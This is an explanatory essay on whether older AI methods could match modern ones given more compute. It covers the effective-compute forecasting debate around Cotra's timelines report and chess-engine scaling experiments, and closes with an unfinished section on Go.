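# Could older AI methods match modern systems if given enough computing power?

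## The claim that compute and algorithms are exchangeable, and the objection to it

AI improves when computers become faster or more numerous, and when researchers find better algorithms, the procedures that computers carry out. Forecasters have to combine these two kinds of progress, and they commonly do so by treating a better algorithm as a multiple of computing power. If a new method reaches the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, they count it as equivalent to ten times the hardware.

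But if a new algorithm is worth ten times the hardware, the old algorithm should perform as well with that much more hardware. By the same reasoning, a method from the 1990s should match a modern one given enough computing power. In December 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, questioned this in a comment on the forum LessWrong. She named three old methods that she thought were unlikely to catch up with their successors: classical game search, an older kind of image classifier, and chatbots with hand-written rules. Her comment came out of an argument about a particular forecast.

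### Compute, production functions and effective compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computer spends on training or running a system. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. During training, a program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on a large set of examples. Running the system means using it after it is finished. Training and running can require very different amounts of compute. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Scott Alexander's 2022 review *Biological Anchors* estimates that training it on the sort of medium-sized computer that runs it would take tens to hundreds of years. An old chess program, by contrast, used nearly all its compute to look ahead during the game, because its author wrote the search procedure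 and perhaps tuned a few values by hand. Giving an old method more compute therefore means more training for some methods and more computation during use for others.

In economics, a production function is a formula that relates output to inputs. For a bakery, the output is loaves and the inputs are flour, ovens and bakers' hours. For AI, the output is capability and the inputs are compute, researchers' labour, data and time. The effect of adding more of one input depends partly on how far it can replace the others. A second oven may save a baker some hours, for example, but it can't replace missing flour.

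The simplest production function that treats algorithms and compute as exchangeable is

capability = g(A × C)

where C is physical compute, A is a number for the quality of the algorithms, and g is any function that rises with its argument. Forecasters call the product A × C effective compute. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* has this definition, and a rough account of one decade in its terms: compute in the largest training runs grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, better algorithms cut the compute needed by about 0.4 a year, and so effective compute grew by about 1. The addition works because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. It also assumes that A is the same number whatever C is, which is the assumption at issue here. Among the limitations listed at the end of the slides is that the framework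 ignores data, so the bakery's flour is missing from the formula altogether.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra based a very influential forecast on this form of the claim. In 2020, as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on risks from AI, she drafted a report on when "transformative AI" might arrive. She told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the term means AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

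She first estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, counting one to ten FLOP for each firing of a synapse. She guessed that a transformative model built with the methods of 2020 would need about ten times as much to run. She estimated training compute separately, in six ways. Three of the estimates extrapolate from how training compute has grown with the size of neural networks, and these run very roughly from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Others are based on the computing that a brain does between birth and adulthood, or that all nervous systems did over the course of evolution. She told Filan that her overall answer spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

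All these figures are for the algorithms of 2020. To carry them forward, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. If R(t) is the compute that the task requires in year t, and T is the halving time, then

R(t) = R(2020) ÷ 2^((t − 2020)/T)

Somebody can first train the model in the year when affordable compute C(t) reaches R(t). Multiplying both sides of C(t) ≥ R(t) by A(t) = 2^((t − 2020)/T) gives A(t) × C(t) ≥ R(2020). The left side is again effective compute, with 2020 as the base year. After adding falling compute prices and growing budgets, Cotra got a median of 2052.

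The halving time was the weakest part. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, in a passage Alexander reprints in his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that started the boom in neural networks. The best 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years because many researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, while nobody can yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model. On later evidence, her figure was much too slow. In the detailed settings, the halving time ran from 2 to 3.5 years,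 depending on which of the six estimates it applied to, and she capped the total saving at between two and five orders of magnitude. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers in general were still in flux.

She also distinguished this steady improvement from breakthroughs, which make an impossible or astronomically expensive training run feasible. Hernandez and Brown's data are evidence about steady improvement, because they compared neural networks with other neural networks, at most seven years apart.

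### Yudkowsky's backtest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the whole approach was unsound. He made his case in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), through an imaginary dialogue between himself and Open Philanthropy. Part of the dialogue is a backtest, which applies a forecasting rule to the past to see whether it would have worked.

If the compute needed for a given result halves every T years, an algorithm n years out of date should need 2^(n/T) times the compute of the current one. Yudkowsky drew three consequences. First, a network from before the transformer (the 2017 design behind current language models), using no other technique newer than 2017, should match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute. Second, the methods of 2006 should play Go at professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo,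 the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Third, the methods that came before deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) should match any deep learning feat from 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

The dialogue does not show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct.

| Feat and the methods allowed | Gap in years | Factor if needs halve every 3 years | Factor if needs halve every 2 years | Yudkowsky's figure |
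|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) with methods of 2017 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | about 2 |
| AlphaGo (2016) with methods of 2006 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 8 to 16 |
| Deep learning of 2021 with methods of 2006 | 15 | 32 | 181 | about 50 |

A halving time of two years and eight months, well inside Cotra's range, gives factors of 1.7, 13 and 49. All three figures apply the same assumption to different gaps, so if it is wrong, they are all wrong. Using the fast end of Cotra's range would raise the Go figure to 32 and the last one to about 180, increases that would probably not have reassured Yudkowsky.

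Yudkowsky did not run any of these experiments, but he expected the consequences to look absurd to anyone who remembered the field in 2006. By his account, making neural networks wider did not help much then, and making them deeper did not work. The entry that won the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that the team did not train one big model instead because nobody then had a standard way to get better results from a model by using far more compute. Yudkowsky thought that support vector machines, the classifiers that were popular before deep learning, also stopped improving with more compute past some point.

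The imaginary Open Philanthropy denies that its view implies any such thing about the past. Yudkowsky left its explanation blank because he could not guess what it would be. One possible reply is that the arrival of deep learning was a breakthrough in Cotra's sense, so the halving time was never meant to cover it. That would answer the objection about the past but weaken the forecast somewhat, because Cotra's median was three decades ahead, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that three decades leave room for several changes of that size. He argued that the makers of advanced AI would take a different route that uses compute in a different way, rather than follow Cotra's route with less compute.

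A second reply is more technical and, on the evidence Cotra had, more damaging to the backtest as a reading of her numbers. Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute a new algorithm needs to reach an old result, whereas Yudkowsky asked how much compute an old algorithm needs to reach a new result. The two factors are equal only if the new algorithm's advantage is the same at every level of performance, and a comparison at AlexNet's level doesn't show that it is. But anyone who gives this reply has already given up the simple form A × C, which needs the two factors to be equal.

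### Shulman, Kosoy and Xu

The first replies under Yudkowsky's essay soon moved from Cotra's forecast to the general question. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, defended forecasting from compute. He wrote that progress in AI has come from compute, human research effort and elapsed time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, and the labour going into AI by only a few. He thought growth in hardware explains more of the progress than growth in labour, on any plausible way of dividing the credit. He therefore argued that a production function for forecasting should contain all three inputs and give compute the most weight. Shulman also attributed part of software progress to compute, since more of it lets researchers run more experiments and leads them to algorithms that are useful only at large scale. In the simple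 form, this means that A depends partly on C.

Kosoy objected to using growth in research labour to judge how much algorithms contributed. He argued that the amount of labour determines how *fast* algorithms improve, so even a workforce of constant size produces better algorithms every year. A small rise in labour therefore doesn't show that algorithms contributed little. Shulman answered that experiments can separate the contributions, for instance by running old and new software on old and new hardware, and he mentioned chess comparisons that the researcher Paul Christiano had recently commissioned. He said that hardware tends to account for the larger share in such studies.

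Kosoy could not see how that fit with what she called some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, a classical game-search method that looks ahead through possible moves and skips lines that cannot change the choice, could match AlphaGo given "some not-crazy advantage in compute". She also asked whether support vector machines with a similar advantage could classify images as well as the best current systems. Her third question was whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program that used hand-written rules to turn a user's sentences into replies, could compete with GPT-3 at any scale.

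She specified a "not-crazy" amount of compute because almost anything is possible with unlimited compute. A program that searched every possible continuation in Go would play perfectly, but as Alexander remarks in *Biological Anchors*, it would need vastly more compute than exists in the world. Such an exchange rate between compute and algorithms is no use to a forecaster. For image classifiers, she made a stronger claim, suspecting that the old methods would fall short even "with any amount of compute with the same training data". TheClause about data isolates the effect of compute. Otherwise, one could also train the old classifier on a thousand times more pictures and credit the extra compute with the improvement.

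Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied with a model consistent with most of her argument. He proposed that every algorithm has an "effective compute regime", a range of budgets within which more compute makes it better. Above that range, returns diminish steeply. Within the small range where an old algorithm still works well, old and new algorithms perform similarly, and the new one's advantage may be equivalent to about ten times more compute (he said he had no idea whether that figure was right for Go). In his view, modern algorithms are better partly because they use compute more efficiently, but also because their range extends to much larger budgets. As an example, he cited published curves comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language network.

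Xu then divided the credit in a way that favours hardware. Suppose an old method stops improving at 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a new one is ten times as efficient up to that point and keeps improving until 10²⁴. Xu would credit the new algorithm with the factor of ten and hardware with the further factor of a million, even though, in his word, the algorithm "unlocked" that compute. One could just as well credit the algorithm with everything the old method could never have reached. Neither split is wrong, because the further gains require both the algorithm and the compute, and there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. The example does settle Kosoy's question in her favour, since the old method does not catch up.

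Xu's model still allows some forecasting. If the performance curves of all known algorithms are drawn on one chart, the upper edge shows the best performance available at each compute budget. If researchers find the right algorithm soon after the compute for it becomes available, progress follows this edge, and forecasters can extrapolate it without knowing which algorithm comes next. Kosoy restated the model in similar terms, but found it "really suspicious" that one smooth relation between compute and performance should persist across very different algorithms. The upper edge for a set of unrelated methods might just as easily have jumps and flat stretches. Shulman's remark that researchers adapt software to the hardware they have gives some reason to expect few long gaps, but no reason to expect a particular slope.

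Kosoy saw another problem with Cotra's forecast. If future AI will use the best algorithm of its time, the brain's computing might serve as an upper bound on what is needed. But the forecast gave most of its weight to estimates for *present-day* neural networks scaled up to the size of a brain, and on Xu's own model those might hit diminishing returns long before that. Xu answered that the requirement can be stated in units of 2020 compute, assuming that the conversion rate for later algorithms improves smoothly over time. Kosoy asked what a unit of 2020 compute means for a task that 2020 algorithms might need an astronomical amount of compute to do, or might not be able to do at all. When the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough, she replied, "I didn't ask how much, I asked what does it even mean."

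### The compute-equivalent gain and its four outcomes

Her complaint is easier to pin down with a definition. Let P_old(C) be the performance that the old algorithm reaches with compute C, and P_new the same for the new one. The compute-equivalent gain f(C) is the factor by which the new algorithm cuts the bill for the same performance:

P_new(C ÷ f(C)) = P_old(C)

If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP for some result and the new one needs 10¹⁸, then f(10²⁰) = 10²⁰/10¹⁸ = 100. The comparison holds everything else fixed, especially training data. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 is the value of f at AlexNet's compute budget. Testing an old method against a new one at other budgets gives more values of f, and there are four possible results.

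The gain from a new method may be a constant factor, meaning that the old method can reach every level of performance the new one reaches by using a fixed multiple of the compute. Such an improvement is scale-invariant. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic scale, the two methods' curves have the same shape, and the new method's curve sits a fixed distance to the left.

The gain may instead grow with scale, in which case the improvement is scale-dependent. Suppose, for illustration, that the old method's error falls as C to the power −0.1 and the new one's as C to the power −0.2. The new method then needs only the square root of the old one's compute, so f(C) = √C. If the old method uses a million units, the gain is a factor of a thousand, and at a trillion units it is a factor of a million. The old method can still match any given result, but the ratio of its compute to the new method's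 grows without limit, and a gain measured on small systems badly understates the gain on large ones. Christiano made a related point about chess in the same thread, where his comparison of hardware and software depended on which year's playing strength he took as the target.

A performance ceiling is a more severe limit. The old algorithm improves for a while, but beyond some level more compute doesn't help if its other inputs are held fixed. For any target above the ceiling, the equation that defines f has no solution. Below it, f(C) grows in proportion to C once the old method has levelled off, because the old method keeps using more compute for the same result, while the compute the new method needs to match that result stays constant. A ceiling can be hard to distinguish from very slow improvement in an experiment of limited size. Xu's phrase "steep diminishing marginal returns" covers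 both.

Finally, compute may hardly be an input to the old method. A program that matches a sentence against a list of hand-written rules finishes almost at once, and a faster computer gives the same result sooner. Its performance curve is therefore flat from the start, and f(C) measures only how much unnecessary compute someone chose to use. Improving the program requires people to write more rules, which is labour in a production function.

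The simple form allows only one of these four, the constant factor. Setting the two algorithms' capabilities equal gives g(A_old × C) = g(A_new × C ÷ f(C)). Since g always rises, the arguments must be equal too, so f(C) = A_new ÷ A_old, which does not depend on C. Letting A depend on C would make the form fit a growing gain, but then a forecaster has to know an algorithm's quality at scales that nobody has tried, and a single halving time no longer supplies it. Even this change fails if the old method has a ceiling, because no finite ratio of A_new to A_old describes a result that the old method never reaches. Yudkowsky's multiples of 2, 8 to 16 and 50 all depend on the factor being constant.

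## Chess engines of the 1990s on modern hardware

Kosoy's first test compared alpha-beta search with AlphaGo, which plays Go, but most measurements of how extra compute affects alpha-beta search come from chess. Chess programs have used the method for decades, many of the old ones still run, and a common rating scale measures their playing strength. Several people have run a new chess engine (a program that chooses moves) at the speed of an old machine, or an old engine at the speed of a new machine. These experiments measure the compute-equivalent gain f(C) almost directly.

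### Search, evaluation and ratings

An engine looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. Suppose White can play A, B or C, and Black has two replies to each. The engine looks two levels ahead, where a level is one move by one side, and scores the final positions in pawns. Positive scores are good for White.

1. It tries A. Black's replies lead to +1 and +2. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +1.
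2. It tries B. The first reply leads to −2. Black can now hold White to −2 or less after B, while A already gives White +1. The second reply cannot change the choice, and the engine skips it.
3. It tries C. The first reply leads to +3, which beats +1, so the engine has to check the second. That one leads to 0, and C is worth 0.
4. It plays A, having scored five positions instead of six.

Alpha is the score White has already secured in another line (+1 when the engine looks at B), and beta is the score Black can hold White to in the current line (−2). The engine abandons a line once beta is no higher than alpha. It still finds the same score as a complete search to the same depth.

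Alpha-beta skipped only one position out of six here, but it can skip a larger share in deeper searches. With b legal moves in each position, a complete search d levels deep has to score b^d positions. Alpha-beta needs to score only about b^(d/2) if it tries the best moves first. If the engine had started with B, it would have had no +1 to compare with and would have scored both replies. Engines therefore do a lot of work to predict which moves to try first, often by running a shallower search beforehand.

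The scores at the end of each line come from the evaluation function. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the one that the open-source engine Stockfish then used. For a position s it computed

v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

where each φ is a feature that people had defined, such as material, mobility, pawn structure or the safety of the king, and each w is its weight. The programmers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine plays out pending captures first. Extra compute during a game buys a deeper search. It does nothing to the formula.

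Ratings use the Elo scale. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points 91%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and two rating lists can give the same engine different ratings. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1500 and national-level players above 2000. Garry Kasparov, the world champion of the 1990s, was rated about 2850.

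### World-champion strength on a home computer

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 using alpha-beta search on 480 chips built only for chess and 30 processors running at 120 MHz. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. The paper also quotes the rule of thumb that Deep Blue's designers used when planning the machine, that each tenfold increase in speed adds 200 Elo points.

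In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the LessWrong author hippke (2020) tested how well a newer chess engine would play on older hardware. He simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions, or nodes, that Stockfish 8 could search. He ran 10,000 simulated matches between the engine, slower versions of itself and a set of older engines, then matched the results to the processor speeds of each year. Stockfish 8, released in 2016, had a rating of about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home PC. It fell to Kasparov's level at 68 million instructions a second, a speed that an Intel 486-DX4 from 1994 could reach.

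A year later hippke repeated the work with more detail, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started from a budget of 17.5 million nodes a move and halved it twelve times. Every fourth step looks like this:

| Nodes per move | Elo | Points lost in the last sixteenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 97 |
| 68,300 | 2802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 899 |

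This time he dated Kasparov's level to the home computers of 1997 instead of 1994. He trusted the new date more because he had used measured Stockfish speeds rather than a general processor benchmark. The date is still imprecise. Interpolating between his figures suggests that Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes a move to reach a rating of 2850. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, which he lists at 6,200 nodes a second, would search that many in about 13 seconds, well under the roughly three minutes a move allowed in a tournament game.

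The rating scale has the opposite effect. hippke took his starting value from a list where engines play only each other, and Regan (2017), in *Truth From Zero?*, considers its ratings too generous by human standards. Leading engines had ratings above 3400 on that list when Stockfish had 3226 on the Top Chess Engine Championship's scale, which Regan prefers. Adding 200 points to the target to allow for this raises the required search to around 340,000 nodes a move, which would take the same Pentium a little under a minute. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that the engine could have played at Kasparov's level on a mid-1990s PC, although hippke gave it more memory than such a machine would have had.

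Nobody knew how to write that program at the time. Engines on ordinary PCs caught up with the best human only in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2902 against Kasparov's 2851, according to AI Impacts, a group that collects historical data on AI. With better software, engines would have reached that level on hardware most of a decade older.

### Old engines with more compute

Kosoy asks the opposite question, which is how much better hardware can improve an old program. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would answer both questions. He asked for two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on hardware from its own era, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute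 the old engine needs to compete. Christiano guessed that the new engine might need around 1% as much compute as its opponent in the first match, and the old engine around 10,000 times as much in the second. A gap like that would mean that much of what people call software progress is adaptation to bigger computers.

hippke took up the second match, and his first attempt mostly showed why it is hard. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* he paired Rebel 6, from one of the strongest engine families of the 1980s and 1990s, with a current Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. That puts it far behind, but a player who never scores has no measurable rating. Going by published ratings, hippke expected to need up to 2,199 games for a single draw. Ten draws would have taken about 15 days on one processor core, and he was on holiday without a good computer.

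Next, hippke compared two versions of Stockfish separated by a smaller gap, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those years, going from 10 million to 78 million nodes a second. An eightfold increase in compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. An independent rating list put the two versions 379 points apart, while the Stockfish team's own tests put them 631 apart, because matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate differences in strength. Dividing 189 by each gap, hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress.

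That probably gives hardware too large a share. Both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they measure only software gains, and the gain from faster processors must be added. Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third, on the independent list, and for less than a quarter on the other. Counting in doublings gives a similar split, with three from hardware and five from software.

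The factor of 32 matters more for Kosoy's purposes than the shares. Stockfish 13 already used a small neural network to evaluate positions, while Stockfish 3, an alpha-beta engine of the old kind, used only hand-made features. The older engine matched the one with a learned evaluation when given 32 times the compute, which is easily practical. hippke had time to test only games of 30 seconds or less, and he assumed without testing that slower games would give the same result.

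Christiano went back further, to the version of the commercial engine Fritz that won the 1995 computer world championship. He compared it with Stockfish 8 rather than a later version with a neural network, because training a neural network takes a lot of compute and he wanted to count only the compute used during play. From graphs that hippke had made, he estimated that Stockfish 8 could have won the championship with about one-fiftieth of Fritz's spending on compute. Running the old software on modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000, so hardware mattered much more by this measure. But if the target is the strength of engines in 2015, Christiano wrote, software looks far more important, since "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance."

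Neither he nor hippke had written up the Fritz results in full by December 2021, so the estimates are less certain than the Stockfish ones. Taken at face value, 50-fold over 21 years means that the compute needed halved every 3.7 years, while the factor of 32 over eight years means it halved every 1.6 years. Cotra's estimate of two to three years lies between them, which gives it some support but doesn't support the assumption that there is a single halving time.

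The factor was also much larger for Deep Blue, as Christiano noted. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion in three minutes. Even with the more cautious target, Stockfish 8 needs about 340,000, roughly a hundred thousand times fewer. This comparison is inexact because Deep Blue's special-purpose chips and Stockfish do different amounts of work per position. But IBM relied on brute speed for the last few hundred rating points, and a better program saves the most computation in that range.

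### Why the exchange rate changes with the target

Each doubling of compute adds fewer rating points as an engine gets stronger. In a comment on Christiano's proposal, hippke put the gain at about 300 points per doubling on very small budgets, 70 in the range where engines usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes experiments from the 1970s that showed the same pattern. Ken Thompson, who co-created the engine Belle, played versions of it with different search depths against each other. Each extra level of depth added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Searching one level deeper requires roughly a sixfold increase in speed, so 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling.

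If the old engine gains Elo slowly near the top, it needs many doublings of compute to match the lead that the new engine's software provides at once. One participant in the exchange with Christiano proposed a rough formula in which Elo is log(log C) + t, where C is compute and t is time, which stands for steady software progress. If compute grows exponentially, log C is proportional to t. Setting constants aside, hardware then contributes log t, which rises at the rate 1/t, and software contributes t, which rises at the rate 1. Hardware therefore adds Elo faster early on, and software adds it faster later. Nobody fitted this formula to data, but it shows how one history can support both of Christiano's conclusions.

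Better pruning has a similar effect. In *Hardware vs Software*, a 2008 thread on the forum TalkChess, michiguel quotes a calculation by another poster, CRoberson. A complete search multiplies the number of positions by about 40 with each level. Alpha-beta cuts the multiplier to 6, and engines had reduced it to 4 by the early 1990s and to 2 by 2008. For a search 20 levels deep, going from 4 to 2 saves a factor of 4²⁰ ÷ 2²⁰, about a million. For a search d levels deep, the old engine needs C = 4^d positions and the new one needs 2^d = √C, so f(C) = √C and the gain grows with scale. Uri Blass objected in the thread that an engine which prunes more plays worse at any given depth, so the million overstates the gain. A better pruning rule still helps more the deeper the engine searches.

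One programmer in the thread argued that some of these rules pay off only on fast machines. He said the search must be fairly deep before it benefits from null-move pruning (letting the opponent move twice, and dropping the line if the position is still good) or late move reductions (searching the less promising moves less deeply). He added that hash tables, where an engine stores positions it has already scored, had to wait until machines had enough memory. The poster michiguel attributed the gains to a "synergistic" effect of hardware and software. Blass disagreed about the pruning rules, which he believed would work on old machines too. He cited matches in which Rybka 3, on one 1.2 GHz processor, was competitive with two strong rivals that each had four processors at 2.4 GHz.

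Memory and tuning complicate all these comparisons. hippke points out that an engine with a large neural network may not run on an old machine. Programmers also test their engines at particular speeds. Stockfish's developers test changes mostly in very short games, with a few million nodes a move, and nobody optimises for the computing power available in 1990. The gain per doubling fell below 70 points at around one million nodes a move for Stockfish 8, but only past four million for Houdini 3, a rival from 2013. Part of this decline is therefore due to the individual engine rather than to alpha-beta search.

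Part of the flattening comes from chess itself. Good players draw most of their games, and draws compress the Elo scale, as Silver and colleagues note. Regan estimates that even perfect play would rate no higher than 3500 or 3600. He reasons that a slightly randomised version of a top engine would still score 10% to 15% against any opponent. If he is right, all strong engines are approaching a limit set by the game, and a flat curve near the top doesn't show that the old algorithm has a performance ceiling of its own. In principle it has none, because a complete alpha-beta search would play perfectly.

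### What the long record can and cannot separate

Grace collected ratings going back to the 1960s and found that engines gained about 50 points a year over four decades. Her estimates of how much of this gain came from hardware were very noisy but consistent with about half. She had direct evidence that software mattered, because on equivalent hardware Rybka 4.1 rated about 200 points above Rybka 1.1, from 2006. An earlier analysis tried to explain all progress between 1978 and 1989 by deeper search on faster machines, which Grace found implausible because it credited none of the progress to better programs.

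Thompson and colleagues seem to contradict her. In their data on engines from 1957 to 2019, computing power grew by a factor of 10⁸. Each tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 242 points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. They leave the remaining 12% to other causes, such as algorithmic improvements that don't depend on computing power.

Hardware and software both improved almost every year. In a regression on computing power alone, the estimated effect of computing power therefore includes any software progress that correlated with it, so the regression can't show how well Fritz would play on a 2019 machine. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* bases its causal argument on engineering experiments rather than the statistics, and concedes in a footnote that chess since 1997 may be an exception. Tests on equal hardware are better evidence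 about software, and they show that newer software added several hundred rating points.

In hippke's data for a single engine, a doubling of computing power adds hundreds of rating points at the bottom of the range and 14 at the top. In Thompson and colleagues' regression across engines of successive eras, the relation is close to a straight line, at about 73 points per doubling. It stays nearly straight because programmers kept replacing engines whose gains had started to flatten with others that made good use of the new machines. The line matches the upper edge that Xu's model predicts, and the same copy of Fritz could not have kept up with it on faster hardware alone.

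### AlphaZero and the learned evaluation

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that dropped nearly everything in the traditional engine. A deep neural network replaced the hand-made features. It took in the position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The program learned both by playing 44 million games against itself over nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to play the games and 64 more to train the network. AlphaZero also replaced alpha-beta with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly follows promising lines and averages the network's estimates of the positions they lead to.

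AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It searched 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and they questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was the better search method for chess.

Many chess programmers thought the match unfair. Regan lists the complaints: Stockfish had a fixed minute for every move, however easy or hard the move was; it played without its usual opening book and endgame tables; and its 64 threads shared a one-gigabyte hash table, which was too small. DeepMind had then released only ten of the games, all AlphaZero wins. Regan notes that a score of 64 to 36 is a lead of just 100 Elo points, and hippke estimates that endgame tables alone are worth about 50. The match shows that a learned evaluation could compete with one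 hand-tuned over decades, but the size of AlphaZero's lead is doubtful.

It also changed both the evaluation and the search. Stockfish's developers soon changed the evaluation alone, though not as an experiment. In August 2020 they added an "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, an idea from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that a network now scored the position at the end of each line, while the alpha-beta search stayed the same. The developers trained the network on the scores that a search of moderate depth had given to millions of positions. Because one move changes only a few of the network's inputs, the engine can update the calculation instead of starting again, so the network runs fast enough on an ordinary processor.

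The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could search per second, but according to the Chessprogramming wiki the engine still tested at least 80 points stronger. Stockfish 12, released a month later, was about 130 points stronger than the previous version, as Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The developers kept the hand-made evaluation for three more years and deleted it in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

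Alpha-beta search has remained on top since. By 2024, Stockfish had finished first in the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row, according to the release notes for Stockfish 17. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design, was the losing finalist in most of the big tournaments Stockfish had won by 2023. Stockfish is still improving, but more slowly. Its developers measured gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19, released later that year. On a hobby tester's February 2026 rating list (SCCT, 2026), versions 17 and 18 were only three points apart, and 73% of their games were drawn.

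More thinking time still narrows the rating gap between older and newer versions. On the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 9, a 2018 version with the hand-made evaluation, by 470 points in short games, 338 in long ones and 268 in very long ones. Draws account for some of the narrowing, since they shrink all rating gaps among top engines. Even so, the ratings show no level at which the old evaluation stops benefiting from search.

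The evaluation function held the old method back in the engines of the 2010s. Developers changed it and kept the search, and the result overtook every other engine. Silver and colleagues had given a reason to expect otherwise, which was that alpha-beta passes the largest evaluation errors up to the final choice, while averaging tends to cancel them. They also mentioned that earlier engines with neural networks had been too slow to compete, and in hindsight speed was the obstacle. It is less clear whether the evaluation function held back Fritz and its contemporaries, because Stockfish 8 surpassed them with a handmade evaluation of its own. Much of that difference must come from pruning and tuning.

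A hand-made evaluation improves when people think of better features and weights, so it depends mainly on human labour. The network improves mainly with more training compute, which the old formula could use only to tune its weights. In chess, more search could make up for a mediocre formula, but this took perhaps 32 times the compute. It also works only if the formula is roughly right to begin with, and *Learning to Play* (2026) observes that nobody managed to write such a formula for Go.

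## Go before and after AlphaGo

Kosoy named AlphaGo in the test, and the chess results only partly apply to Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A player removes an opponent's group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but by 2006, when chess engines on ordinary PCs had caught up with the best humans, Go programs still lost to moderately good amateurs.

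### Why alpha-beta search did poorly at Go

Part of the reason is the number of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, against about 250 and 150 for Go. A complete search would cover more than 10¹²³ lines of play in chess and nearly 10³⁶⁰ in Go, so a program has to stop searching early in either game.

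With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta search scores about b^(d/2) positions to look d levels ahead, where b is the number of legal moves. If compute grows by a factor k, the extra depth Δd follows from b^(Δd/2) = k:

Δd = 2 × log k ÷ log b

For k = 1,000, this gives 2 × 3 ÷ 2.40, or about 2.5 extra levels, in Go and 2 × 3 ÷ 1.54, or about 3.9, in chess. Each extra level requires about 16 times the compute in Go and 6 times in chess.

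That disadvantage alone would not have been decisive. Chess engines cut their multiplier per level from 6 to about 2 by spending little time on moves that looked poor, and a Go program could in principle do the same. But it would need a way to tell which moves look poor, and Go programmers had not found a good one.

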